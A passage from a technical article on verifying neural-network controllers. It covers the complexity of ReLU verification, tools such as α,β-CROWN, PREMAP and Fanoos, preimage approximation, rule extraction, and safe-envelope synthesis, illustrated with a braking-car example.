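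Karg and Lucia also found an output condition that needs no computation. They append two layers to a trained controller. These layers clip its output to the actuator's lower and upper limits and leave commands within those limits unchanged. The two ReLUs in the example network likewise keep u between 0 and 5 for every state.

### Why exact checking is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an unwanted output from a given input region is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe both the region and the set of unwanted outputs. Schilling and Zimmermann recount in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that Katz and colleagues gave the original proof, which Sälzer and Lange later repaired. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time.

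For a ReLU network, the proposed solution can be an activation pattern. The pattern makes the network affine, and linear programming then determines quickly whether any input with this pattern gives an unwanted output. The hard part is finding the right pattern, and a short construction shows why. Take a logical formula made up of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and its output is the sum of these terms:

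- for each clause, 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up the clause's variables and counts "not x" as 1 − x;
- for each variable, ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x).

A clause's term is 1 if s is at least 1 and less than 1 otherwise. A variable's term is 1 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. With m clauses and n variables, the output therefore reaches m + n only if the formula can be satisfied. The network needs just one hidden layer, so a fast exact method for all ReLU networks would also quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied.

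A complete tool could always settle an open-loop check, but no algorithm can decide in general whether the closed loop ever reaches a given state. Schilling and Zimmermann construct a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that performs one step of a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can in principle run any program. The physical system in their construction returns the network's output as its next input. Deciding whether this loop ever reaches a given state would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

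### Tools and their costs in 2026

α,β-CROWN works in three stages. It first searches for a violating input by following gradients from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds for the whole region, and if these are inconclusive, it starts splitting. It discards every piece that passes and cuts the others again, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out, it returns "unknown", which is a different answer from "falsified". Engineers can also run it from MATLAB, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates.

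The tool placed first among 13 entrants in the 2026 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition for open-loop checks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in 2025, when eight teams took part (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The scoring discourages guessing, since a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero.

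SobolBox, the entrant that finished twelfth, estimates the output range from samples and local optimisation. It reports a proof if the estimated range contains no violation, though its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound.

The table lists some of the problem sets. The last column gives the average time allowed per problem, which is the total time allowed for a set divided by its number of problems. A tool may have needed much less time.

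| Problem set | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | stabilising a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | about 30 s |
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | about 2 min |
| LinearizeNN | steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min |
| CIFAR100 | classifying images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| VGGNet16 | classifying images | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min |

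LinearizeNN comes closest to an extracted envelope. It approximates a controller with a set of linear models, one per input region, and a tool has to prove that the network's output stays within a given margin of the linear model in that region.

Controllers are often much smaller than the image classifiers in the table. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks in a parallel event for closed-loop tools, including a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons and a controller for a simple car model with a single hidden layer of 500. The size of such networks is unlikely to be the obstacle to an open-loop check.

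The number of parameters is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 problems vary a single pixel, and others vary every pixel. The CIFAR100 set excludes problems that basic linear bounds could already solve, so its problems are harder than a random selection would be.

The number of inputs that vary matters more, especially for tools that split the region. Halving every side of a box three times gives 64 pieces with two inputs and 32,768 with the five inputs of ACAS Xu, which a graphics processor can still handle. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR100 image, halving every side even once is infeasible, and splitting on neurons is the practical choice. Having few inputs also limits the number of activation patterns that can occur. A hidden layer of 500 neurons has 2⁵⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, but with four inputs at most about 2.6 billion of them can occur.

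When a tool splits on neurons, its running time depends on how many are undecided. Ten undecided neurons give at most 1,024 combinations, and 40 give at most about a trillion, although good bounds rule out most of them early. The width of the region largely determines how many neurons are undecided, because a neuron is undecided only if its argument changes sign somewhere in the region. Narrow regions are therefore quick to check individually, but an envelope needs more of them to cover the invariant.

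## Which inputs lead to a given output

Bounding methods start with a region of states and compute a set containing every command the network can output there. Engineers can also start with a set of commands Q and look for its preimage, the set of all states x for which nn(x) lies in Q. The preimage is the most precise input condition for the network to output a command in Q.

The example network, u = 5 − ReLU(5 − ReLU(0.5w − 0.1p)), coasts exactly when its inner neuron is inactive. The preimage of coasting therefore consists of the states with

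p ≥ 5w.

Coasting for a second is safe if p > w + w²/10. The network's rule guarantees this for closing speeds below 40 m/s, where 5w exceeds w + w²/10. At 45 m/s, the network coasts from 225 m, although coasting is safe only beyond 247.5 m. A car that coasts for a second from 225 m has 180 m left and needs 202.5 m to stop, so even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the other car at 15 m/s. Above 50 m/s, the network coasts in every state from which the car could still stop.

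A closing speed of 45 m/s is 162 km/h, so any number of tests at ordinary speeds would miss this fault. A forward check would find it if the region included such speeds. The preimage also shows where the fault begins, because we can compare the formula for the network's condition with the formula for the safe one. The result covers only coasting, so the network's partial braking needs a separate check.

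### Why exact preimages are expensive

In larger networks, the preimage rarely has such a short description. The network is affine on each activation region, so if linear inequalities define Q, linear inequalities also define the set of states in that region whose outputs lie in Q. This set is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, and the preimage is the union of these polytopes over all activation regions. The same holds for networks that score several actions and choose the one with the highest score, because linear inequalities also define Q when it is the set of outputs in which a given action scores at least as high as every other action.

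Neighbouring polytopes sometimes merge into one. The example network brakes at 1 m/s² or less when p ≥ 5w − 10, and this single condition spans two activation regions. In general, though, the polytopes' sides don't line up, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing an exact preimage is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula like the one in the last section. Even finding one solution to such a formula is difficult.

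Computing exact preimages is slow even for small networks. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran Matoba and Fleuret's exact method on nine aircraft collision avoidance networks, each with 21 hidden neurons. On average, a preimage had 131 polytopes and took 6,363 seconds (about 106 minutes) to compute. For a network with 20 hidden neurons that assigns positions to four parking lots, the method took about 53 minutes per lot and produced 7 to 20 polytopes. It could not handle controllers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

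### Outer and inner approximations

Tools for larger networks enclose the preimage from one side. An outer approximation contains the whole preimage and gives a necessary condition for the output, while an inner approximation lies inside the preimage and gives a sufficient one. The right choice depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to compute | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| the network coasts only where coasting is safe | outer approximation for coasting | it lies inside the safe region |
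| the network brakes firmly wherever it must | inner approximation for firm braking | it contains the whole region that requires firm braking |
| the network has a real fault | inner approximation for coasting | it overlaps the states of the invariant where coasting is dangerous |
| an extracted envelope has no gaps | outer approximations for output sets that together include every command | nothing further |

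An inner approximation for coasting can hide a fault, because it might lie entirely inside the safe region only by leaving out dangerous states, such as those near 225 m at 45 m/s. If an outer approximation extends beyond the safe region, that may be a false alarm, since the network might not coast in the states outside that region.

### How PREMAP computes them

PREMAP, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, computes both kinds of approximation as sets of non-overlapping polytopes. It takes a network, a box of inputs and an output set defined by linear inequalities. We can follow its steps on the example network with w = 20 and p between 60 and 140 m, looking for the values of p at which the network brakes at 1 m/s² or less. The true answer is p ≥ 90 m, which covers 50 m of the 80 m range.

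PREMAP writes each output inequality as g(x) ≥ 0, where g is the network with one more linear layer. For the inequality u ≤ 1, g = 1 − u. PREMAP then computes linear bounds on g, as in the last section. The inputs where the lower bound is at least zero form a half-space, and all of them satisfy the inequality because g is at least as large as its lower bound. Intersecting the half-spaces for all the inequalities with the box gives an inner polytope. The upper bounds give an outer polytope in the same way.

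In the example, the inner neuron's argument 10 − 0.1p falls from 4 to −4, so the neuron is undecided. Its upper line gives u ≤ 7 − 0.05p, which is at most 1 when p ≥ 120. The inner approximation therefore contains 20 m of the 50 m.

**Optimising the bounds.** The outer approximation uses the neuron's lower line, so it depends on the slope α. With α = 0 it contains the whole range, with α = 0.5 it shrinks to p ≥ 80, and with α = 1 it gives the exact answer, p ≥ 90. PREMAP uses gradient descent to search for slopes that make an inner polytope as large as possible or an outer one as small as possible, whereas a verifier would choose the slopes that give the best worst-case bound. PREMAP estimates the volume from random samples and replaces the yes-or-no test "is this sample in the polytope?" with a smooth function, which has a usable gradient.

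The inner approximation in the example depends only on the upper line, so no choice of slope improves it. PREMAP therefore splits the range in half at 100 m. Below 100 m, the neuron is active and the bound is exact, so the preimage there is p ≥ 90. Above 100 m, the neuron is inactive and every state belongs to the preimage. Together, the two pieces form the exact preimage.

PREMAP splits the region where the estimated volumes of the polytope and the preimage differ most. It tries a cut along each input and keeps the most promising one. Early inner polytopes are often empty, so their volume is uninformative. PREMAP instead scores how close the samples come to satisfying the inequalities. On the controllers, this score reduced the number of inner polytopes by 43.6% on average and the time by 51.0%, compared with a score based on volume alone.

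The user can split on neurons instead. PREMAP then picks the undecided neuron that divides the samples most evenly. For controllers, cutting the inputs usually works better because one cut can settle several neurons at once. In one comparison, for a controller balancing a pole on a cart, PREMAP needed 3 polytopes with input cuts and 106 with neuron splits. For a lunar lander, neuron splits needed more polytopes but took less than half as long.

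**Coverage and stopping.** Coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage, so it is at most 100% for an inner approximation and at least 100% for an outer one. Since the true volume is unknown, PREMAP estimates it from the share of samples whose output lies in Q. It stops when the estimated coverage reaches a target or it hits an iteration limit. The user can stop it earlier and still have a valid approximation.

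Sampling affects which regions PREMAP splits and when it stops, but each polytope follows from proved bounds. The coverage figure is only an estimate, so PREMAP's predecessor, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023), checks it when proving that at least a given share of a region leads to the desired output. Once the estimate reaches the target, the method computes the exact volume of the polytopes before accepting the claim.

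### Results on controllers

The table gives PREMAP's results on three controllers, with a target coverage of 75% for inner and 125% for outer approximations. Each entry lists the number of polytopes, the coverage and the time.

| Controller and command | Range of one input | Inner | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cart-pole: push left | angular velocity −2 to −1 | 25; 77%; 13 s | 1; 121%; 2 s |
| cart-pole: push left | angular velocity −2 to 0 | 66; 76%; 31 s | 22; 125%; 11 s |
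| lunar lander: fire main engine | vertical velocity −2 to 0 | 97; 75%; 76 s | 90; 125%; 72 s |
| wingman aircraft: first rudder and throttle option | vertical position −0.3 to 0.3 | 677; 75%; 590 s | 43; 124%; 42 s |

The cart-pole network has four inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Three of the inputs ranged over cart positions from −1 to 1, cart velocities from 0 to 2 and pole angles from −0.2 to 0. The lander's network has eight inputs and hidden layers of the same size. Its input ranges included horizontal positions from −1 to 0, heights from 0 to 1, horizontal velocities from 0 to 2, a range of tilts, and readings near 1 from the contact sensors on both legs. The wingman's network, which steers an aircraft back into formation, has two layers of 256 neurons.

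The 2023 version needed 159 polytopes and 135 seconds for the lander with vertical velocities from −2 to 0. For velocities from −0.5 to 0, it needed 38 polytopes and 34 seconds. In the aircraft example, Zhang and colleagues looked for the states in which a collision avoidance network advises "clear of conflict". The altitude difference ranged from −8,000 to 8,000 feet, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation ranged from 0 to 40 seconds. The aircraft's own climb rate ranged from −100 to 100 feet per second, while the intruder's was fixed at 30. The tool found 12 polytopes covering 91.0% of the preimage in 11.3 seconds. The exact method took almost two hours and produced 131 polytopes. The network in this example is much smaller than the collision avoidance networks that Teuber and colleagues checked, which have six hidden layers of 45 neurons.

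An inner approximation with 75% coverage does not prove that a controller acts wherever it must, because the missing quarter may contain states that require the command. In one PREMAP example, a lander is to the left of the pad, moving right and descending fast, and should fire its main engine to avoid a hard landing. PREMAP proved in 429 seconds, using 120 polytopes, that the network fires the engine in 90% of this region of states. In the remaining 10%, the network may do something else, or the bounds may be too loose to tell. Proving that the lander always fires its engine in this region would require 100% coverage.

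Partial answers are still useful when a property fails an ordinary check. For a cart-pole property with angular velocities from −1.642 to 0, the verifier α,β-CROWN correctly reported that the property does not hold everywhere in the region. In under four seconds, PREMAP returned two polytopes covering about 95% of the states where it does hold. An engineer could use these polytopes as input conditions and investigate the remaining states. However, a list of 97 polytopes over eight inputs is hard to read. The explanation tool Fanoos answers "when do you" questions with named conditions instead.

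Invprop, an earlier method by Kotha and colleagues, uses the output condition to tighten the bounds on neurons inside the network. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Invprop took 225 seconds and used 196 polytopes to compute an outer approximation for cart-pole, while PREMAP took 6 seconds and used 8. Invprop's approximation was tighter, with a coverage of 112% against 124% for PREMAP, so its greater precision accounts for part of the extra time. On the lander, PREMAP was faster and its approximation was tighter.

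### Newer methods and backward analysis of the closed loop

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses the same construction of polytopes from linear bounds. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) criticises such methods because they have no theoretical bound, known in advance, on the quality of the approximation. These methods have to estimate coverage by sampling as they run, which can make them slow on large problems. The paper proposes a method whose guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen δ. This may be enough to describe a network, but a proof of closed-loop safety that relied on the guarantee could be wrong with probability up to δ.

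Another approach changes the model so that its preimages are easy to compute. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) introduces TRIO, a framework that builds predictors from nonlinear transformations. When one works backwards, each transformation reduces to a single number, a radius, so the preimages have an explicit form. The paper proves that such models can approximate any continuous function and its preimages as closely as desired. The approach suits engineers who can still choose the type of model. Engineers with an existing ReLU controller would have to train a TRIO model to imitate it and then bound the difference between the two.

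Backward methods can also include the physical system. Backward reachability looks for all states from which the closed loop can enter a target set, such as the collision states, within a given time. Bak and Tran searched backward in this way for collisions under ACAS Xu. A safety proof needs an outer approximation of these states. If the approximation contains no starting state, no run reaches a collision within that time. As in forward closed-loop analysis, the guarantee covers a limited period and the approximation error compounds.

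### Dividing the input space exactly

For a small controller, an alternative is to divide the whole input space into pieces on which the network is affine. This gives the exact preimage of every output set at once. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, analyse the cost for networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron changes between active and inactive along a hyperplane, a flat boundary such as p = 5w. With N neurons and n inputs, these boundaries create at most

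C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n)

regions, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N neurons. For a fixed number of inputs, this grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Within each region, linear programming can check the output condition quickly. If the physical system is linear too, the same kind of check determines whether the next state stays in a given polytope, which is what an invariant requires.

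The number of inputs is the main obstacle. A layer of 64 neurons creates at most 679,121 regions with four inputs and about 5.1 billion with eight. Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar polynomial result for an architecture that takes the maximum of several minimums of affine functions. Any ReLU network can be converted to this form, but a deep network may become exponentially larger.

A decision tree is a convenient way to store the pieces. For the example network, the tree tests whether p ≥ 5w and, if not, whether p ≤ 5w − 50. Its three leaves, for coasting, full braking and partial braking, match the network's three activation patterns.

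In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) build such trees for controllers that choose among a few commands. At each node, their algorithm splits the remaining states on a neuron that is active for some of them and inactive for others. When no such neuron is left, it splits wherever two commands can each have the highest score. It creates a leaf when one command has the highest score for all the remaining states. The algorithm uses linear programs to detect empty branches and never builds them. The leaves with a given command together form that command's exact preimage.

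Chang and colleagues converted each of their controllers into a tree in less than 60 seconds. The controllers were small, with two or four inputs. One for driving a car out of a valley had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the cart-pole controllers shown had one or two layers of 8. The trees grew faster for cart-pole, which has four inputs, than for the car, which has two. The smallest network, with one hidden neuron, became a tree with three leaves. A closed-loop proof for this network took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 time steps, while the proof for its tree took that long only beyond 64. A step-by-step analysis ran up to 21 times faster on the trees than on the networks for the car, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole.

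### States that the system never reaches

Backward computation can work mostly on irrelevant states. For example, the lander's box includes states where the craft is falling at height 1 with both legs on the ground, which could hardly occur in a real descent. Teuber and colleagues argue that the invariant and limits on the input values make their own check more efficient, and that a backward computation alone would lose this efficiency.

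For gaps p up to 250 m and closing speeds w up to 50 m/s, the example network brakes fully when p ≤ 5w − 50, but less than 5% of this region satisfies the invariant p > w²/10. In the rest of the region, the car can't be guaranteed to stop in time, whatever the network does. High coverage is therefore a poor measure of success, since an inner approximation that covers 95% of the region could omit every state that satisfies the invariant.

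Computing the preimage within the invariant fixes this. PREMAP accepts any polytope as its input region. It encloses the polytope in a box and adds the polytope's inequalities to every piece. The braking car's invariant has a curved boundary, but straight lines can enclose it. For example, every state in the invariant satisfies p ≥ 5w − 62.5, because w²/10 is never smaller than 5w − 62.5. This one inequality reduces the full-braking preimage to a band at most 12.5 m high and removes almost 88% of its area. More lines would enclose the invariant more tightly.

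The enclosing region must contain the whole invariant, or the result could miss a reachable fault. Restricting the computation to this region also requires deriving an invariant from the physics before the backward computation starts. The coasting fault remains after the restriction because at 45 m/s and 225 m the car needs only 202.5 m to stop, so it is still inside the invariant.

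## Describing a network in readable conditions

To compare PREMAP's long lists of polytopes with a safe envelope, or discuss them with a certification authority, an engineer needs fewer cases, described in familiar terms. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) presents a tool that answers questions about a trained network in such terms. A conference version followed in 2022, and Mitsch later named the tool as a way to obtain both halves of an envelope's cases.

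The user gives Fanoos limits for every input and a library of predicates, which are named conditions such as "pole 2 angle high". Each name stands for an exact formula over the network's inputs, its outputs or both. "High" might mean above the 90th percentile of some sample data. The user's questions and Fanoos's answers both use these predicates.

| Question | Example | The answer describes |
|---|---|---|
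| when do you …? | When do you move slowly or steer left? | all states that may produce this response |
| what do you do when …? | What do you do when you are close to the target? | all responses that may occur in these states |
| what are the circumstances in which …? | In which circumstances are you close to the target and steering near the centre? | all pairs of state and response that may fit |

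The first two questions correspond to the two ways of reading an envelope's cases, and answering the third gives both halves of a case together. Answers to the third question can use predicates that relate the command to the state, such as |u + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25 for the car in the crosswind.

Each question also has a "usually" form, such as "when do you usually steer left?", for which Fanoos uses random samples instead of proof. A formal analysis must include every state, even isolated ones that a real system would almost never reach. The "usually" form tends to leave these out.

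### From boxes to named conditions

As an example, we can use the algorithm to find when the braking network coasts, for gaps p up to 200 m and closing speeds w up to 40 m/s. The true answer is p ≥ 5w, which covers exactly half of this range.

Fanoos first halves the range of every input, which gives four boxes here and 128 for a network with seven inputs. It computes an output range for each box by interval propagation. A solver for logical formulas then checks whether any state in the box, combined with any command in the output range, matches the question. If none does, Fanoos discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box across its longest side, measured relative to that input's full range, and repeats the check on the pieces. It makes two pieces with probability 0.8 and three with probability 0.2. Fanoos stops cutting when boxes reach a size the user chooses, and the answer includes every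 box of that size it has not ruled out.

Suppose every cut makes two pieces and cutting stops when each box spans a quarter of each range. Of the 16 boxes, Fanoos discards three and keeps 13, which cover 81% of the range. Three of the 13 contain only one coasting state each. For example, in the box with gaps from 50 to 100 m and closing speeds from 20 to 30 m/s, the network coasts only at the corner p = 100, w = 20. Random samples would almost certainly miss these corners, so the "usually" form would keep ten boxes.

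Fanoos may then merge neighbouring boxes that together form a larger box. It allows small mismatches between their sides, which can only enlarge the result. Finding the best way to merge boxes is NP-hard, so Fanoos uses a greedy method.

Next, Fanoos replaces the boxes with names. For each box, it looks for predicates that are true throughout the box, preferring specific ones. To find the specific ones, it samples points around the box at growing distances and selects the predicates that become false closest to the box. It then builds a set cover, a selection of predicates that together describe all the boxes. At each step, it adds the predicate that applies to the most boxes in which one of the predicate's variables still lacks a description. A second pass drops predicates that the rest make redundant. If no predicate fits a box, Fanoos prints the box's numerical ranges instead.

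The result is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is one condition or several joined by "and". Suppose the library for the braking car has only two predicates, "long gap" for p ≥ 100 and "slow approach" for w ≤ 20. Together they describe 12 of the 13 boxes, so the result is "long gap, or slow approach, or a gap of 50 to 100 m with a closing speed of 20 to 30 m/s". The "usually" form omits the third alternative.

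### What an answer guarantees

Every coasting state within the input limits lies in one of the boxes that Fanoos keeps, and every such box lies inside one of the alternatives. The answer to a "when do you" question is therefore a necessary input condition, meaning that the network coasts only if one of the alternatives holds. It is not a sufficient condition, because the alternatives may also include states in which the network does not coast. At p = 100 and w = 40, for example, the gap is long, but the network brakes fully.

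An answer to "what do you do when" contains every command that the network gives in the region, so the region and the answer form a valid case of an extracted envelope. An answer to "when do you" covers only the response asked about, so an envelope needs several such answers to avoid gaps. The guarantee holds only within the user's input limits, so these must contain the whole invariant.

None of this holds for the "usually" form, which can miss states that random samples miss, so a safety proof cannot rely on its answers. "Usually" also does not mean "most of the time", because Fanoos keeps a box if even one sample matches.

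The scores that Fanoos prints next to each alternative are also easy to misread. In one session, a user asked when a pendulum controller usually outputs a low torque together with a high estimate of the state's value. Fanoos gave six alternatives. The first, "x near normal levels", where x is the cart's position, had a score of 61%. This means that the alternative applies to 61% of the volume of the boxes that Fanoos kept, not that the network responds this way in 61% of the states where the cart is near its normal position. Bayani and Mitsch explain that finding the second percentage would take considerable extra computation.

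### Tests with simulated users

Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos on two learned models. One is a neural network that controls an inverted double pendulum by moving a cart to keep two poles, joined end to end, upright. Its seven inputs include the cart's position and speed and the angle and rotation rate of each pole. If Fanoos stops cutting at an eighth of each input's range and cannot discard any boxes, it could end up with about 2.1 million. The other model is a polynomial regression that predicts a computer's processor usage from five measurements, so it is neither a neural network nor a controller.

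The pendulum's library had 62 predicates for inputs, 12 for outputs and 4 for both together. The processor model's library had 33, 19 and 8. Scripts simulated users in over 130 interactions. Each interaction began with a random question, followed by requests for a less abstract answer and then a more abstract one, or the reverse. The table shows the median changes in the answers.

| Change in | Pendulum: less abstract | Pendulum: more abstract | Processor: less abstract | Processor: more abstract |
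|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of boxes | +2 | −16 | +8,417.5 | −8,678 |
| alternatives | +2 | −2.5 | +7 | −7.5 |
| different named predicates | +1 | −4.5 | +1 | −1 |
| numerical box ranges | +1.5 | −1.5 | +2 | −2 |

All the changes go in the requested direction. For the boxes, this is expected because Fanoos often responds to a request by changing the size at which cutting stops. The wording is better evidence of a change in abstraction. For the pendulum, the share of predicates with the human label "more abstract" rose by a median of 0.77 after requests for abstraction and fell by a median of 0.75 after requests for detail. For the processor model, the median change was less than 0.02 after either kind of request.

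These tests measure how explanations change on request. They do not show whether people understand the answers, and they do not compare any answer with a safe envelope.

### Few readable cases or many tight ones

In the pendulum session, asking for less abstraction produced 18 alternatives in place of the original six. One of the 18 combined conditions on both poles' angles, both rotation rates and the cart's speed. More detail makes an answer tighter but harder to read, and a safety proof may need more detail than people can comfortably read.

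In the braking-car example, coasting for a second is safe if p > w + w²/10. The answer "long gap or slow approach" includes a gap of 10 m at a closing speed of 20 m/s, where coasting for a second would cause a collision. The network brakes fully in that state, but the answer is too coarse to exclude it. For closing speeds from 10 to 25 m/s, boxes with sides a sixteenth of each range are small enough. Fanoos would keep 63 of them, and coasting is safe throughout each one. If the sides were twice as long, some of the boxes it kept would include unsafe states.

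A better vocabulary can make an answer short and tight. Fanoos accepts any predicate that comes with a suitable logical formula, so an engineer could add p > w + w²/10 to the library under the name "safe to coast". This predicate is true throughout all 63 boxes, so it could replace them as the answer to "when do you coast?". That answer would also prove that the network coasts only where coasting is safe at these speeds.

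The predicate in this example comes from the physics rather than the network. Mitsch lists extracting an envelope from a network as an open challenge, because finding, refining and certifying the conditions requires closely integrating network analysis, envelope synthesis and theorem proving. Fanoos provides the network analysis and lets engineers adjust the granularity when a proof fails.

Bayani and Mitsch treat the automatic creation of predicates as a separate problem. Two recent systems for communication networks approach it differently. REGUARD, the subject of *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026), turns observations of a controller's normal behavior into threshold conditions. It uses these conditions to learn rules for correcting risky decisions, searches for scenarios that defeat the rules, and relearns the full rule set with the new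 data. DeRAN, from *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses only predicates that engineers can trace to protocol specifications, and fits a table of if-then rules to the controller's decisions. Both systems learn their rules from data, so the rules would need a proof before they could support a safety argument.

### Rules learned first and proved afterwards

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) looks for sufficient conditions, which Fanoos does not provide. The tool runs the network on many examples and records which neurons in a chosen layer are active, or what values they take. It then trains a decision tree on these records to predict whether the output has a desired property. Each path through the tree that leads only to examples with the property becomes a rule. In the braking network, such a rule could be "if the inner neuron is inactive, the car coasts",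 which amounts to the condition p ≥ 5w. In larger networks, a rule about neurons corresponds to a union of convex regions of inputs, which may be much harder to read.

A learned rule can be false even if it fits all the training data. Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate Prophecy on a network that recognises handwritten digits. One rule for the digit 2 held for all 917 training images that met its condition, but failed for about 5% of the test images that met it. Prophecy therefore tries to prove a rule with Marabou, a solver for neural networks. It encloses the examples behind the rule in a box, and Marabou searches the box for a counterexample. If Marabou finds one or runs out of time, Prophecy fixes the neurons in the layer to the values of a single example and tries again. If that fails too, it also fixes the input, so the proof must succeed but covers only that input. For an envelope,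 the size of the proved region would therefore matter as much as the proof.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that checking a rule on a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, which mirrors the NP-completeness of finding an unwanted output. The result covers several readable kinds of rule, including "if at least three of these five conditions hold" and rules about trends, such as "the network never brakes less when the gap is smaller and the closing speed is higher". Running two copies of the network side by side and comparing their outputs turns a trend into an ordinary condition on a larger network. Wurm also shows that deciding whether a set of rules contradicts itself, or whether it determines the output for every input, is at least as hard as checking a rule.

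### Proofs about a simpler copy

Another way to get readable conditions is distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied it to groups of five to seven drones that exchange messages. Their trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test states. Agreement fell to 78.2% when the trees used raw measurements instead of features such as the distance to the nearest target, so the vocabulary mattered here too. They used the PRISM model checker, which computes the probabilities of events, and found that 16 of 18 properties held. The collision probability was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

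These results apply to the trees, which only imitate the networks, whereas the trees of Chang and colleagues are exact. Tree and network disagree in 2.1% of states, which could include the dangerous ones. Farooq and Iqbal address this by simulating the original networks, and the results were within 0.6 percentage points of the computed ones. This is good evidence for typical flights, but not proof. The model also relies on simulations to estimate how neighbouring drones behave. The trees are also hard to read, with about 1,800 leaves per drone.

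Extraction can also produce a finite-state controller, which has a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports extraction times of 2 to 8 minutes for networks that took about 23 minutes to train. Verification takes longer as the extracted controller grows. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts such controllers for program-like tasks. Its proofs cover the extracted controllers and apply to the networks only under additional conditions. If engineers run the extracted controller instead of the network, the proofs apply directly.

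*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses differentiable weightless controllers, which do not have this gap. They divide the inputs into finitely many cells and can be written exactly as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logical operations. A verifier can then work through the cells instead of bounding neurons over continuous regions. The coarse inputs seem to reduce performance very little, as such controllers have matched conventional networks on demanding tasks such as controlling a simulated humanoid.

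## Deriving a safe envelope from the physics

The condition for coasting safely, p > w + w²/10, can be derived from the braking car's equations of motion without reference to a network. A safe envelope consists of such conditions. Its output condition Q(x,u) should be true when choosing u in state x keeps the system safe, whatever the surroundings do.

This definition is circular. A command is acceptable if the system stays safe until the next call and then still has an acceptable command, which must itself leave an acceptable command, and so on. An invariant I breaks the circle, provided that every state in I is safe. A command is then acceptable if the system, holding that command, stays in I until the next call:

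`Q(x,u) = [plant] I`

As before, plant stands for the timer and the equations of motion. For the braking car, the invariant I is p > w²/10. We found it by noticing that full braking stops the car soonest. Other systems have no such obvious best action, and researchers have automated the search for the invariant.

### A sketch with blanks

CESAR, the synthesis tool of Kabra and colleagues, starts from a model that is complete except for its conditions:

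`assum ∧ ▢ → [( ((?▢₁; act₁) ∪ … ∪ (?▢ₙ; actₙ)); plant )*] safe`

The engineer supplies the actions, the equations of motion, the safety condition and basic assumptions, such as that the brakes work. CESAR fills the blank on the left with an invariant and each numbered blank with a guard, which is the condition under which the controller may take that action.

Setting the invariant to "false" gives a valid but useless solution, because no starting state qualifies and the formula is trivially true. CESAR therefore looks for the best solution. One solution is better than another if its invariant is strictly larger, or if the invariants are equal and its guards allow more.

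### The best solution as a game

To define the best solution, Kabra and colleagues use differential game logic, which adds a second player to dL. The controller chooses an action in each cycle. Its opponent chooses how long the cycle lasts, up to T, and how many cycles there are. The symbol ∩ marks a choice that belongs to the controller, and the box now means that the controller has a strategy that works against every choice by the opponent. For example,

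`[(v := 1 ∩ v := −1); {x' = v}] x ≠ 0`

is true whenever x starts anywhere but zero, because the controller can always move away from zero. If x starts at zero, the opponent stops the motion immediately and wins.

The best invariant and guards are

`I* = [( (act₁ ∩ … ∩ actₙ); plant )*] safe`

`Gᵢ* = [actᵢ; plant] I*`

The invariant I* contains every state from which a perfect controller could keep the system safe forever. From any other state, the opponent can force a safety violation, so no valid solution has a larger invariant. Each guard allows its action wherever taking that action for one cycle keeps the system inside I*.

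These formulas are exact, but a controller can't use them directly. Checking whether a state belongs to I* means solving a game with an unlimited number of rounds, which the controller would have to do between two calls. The controller needs an explicit formula that contains only arithmetic, comparisons and logical operators such as "and" and "or".

### From the game to the train's formulas

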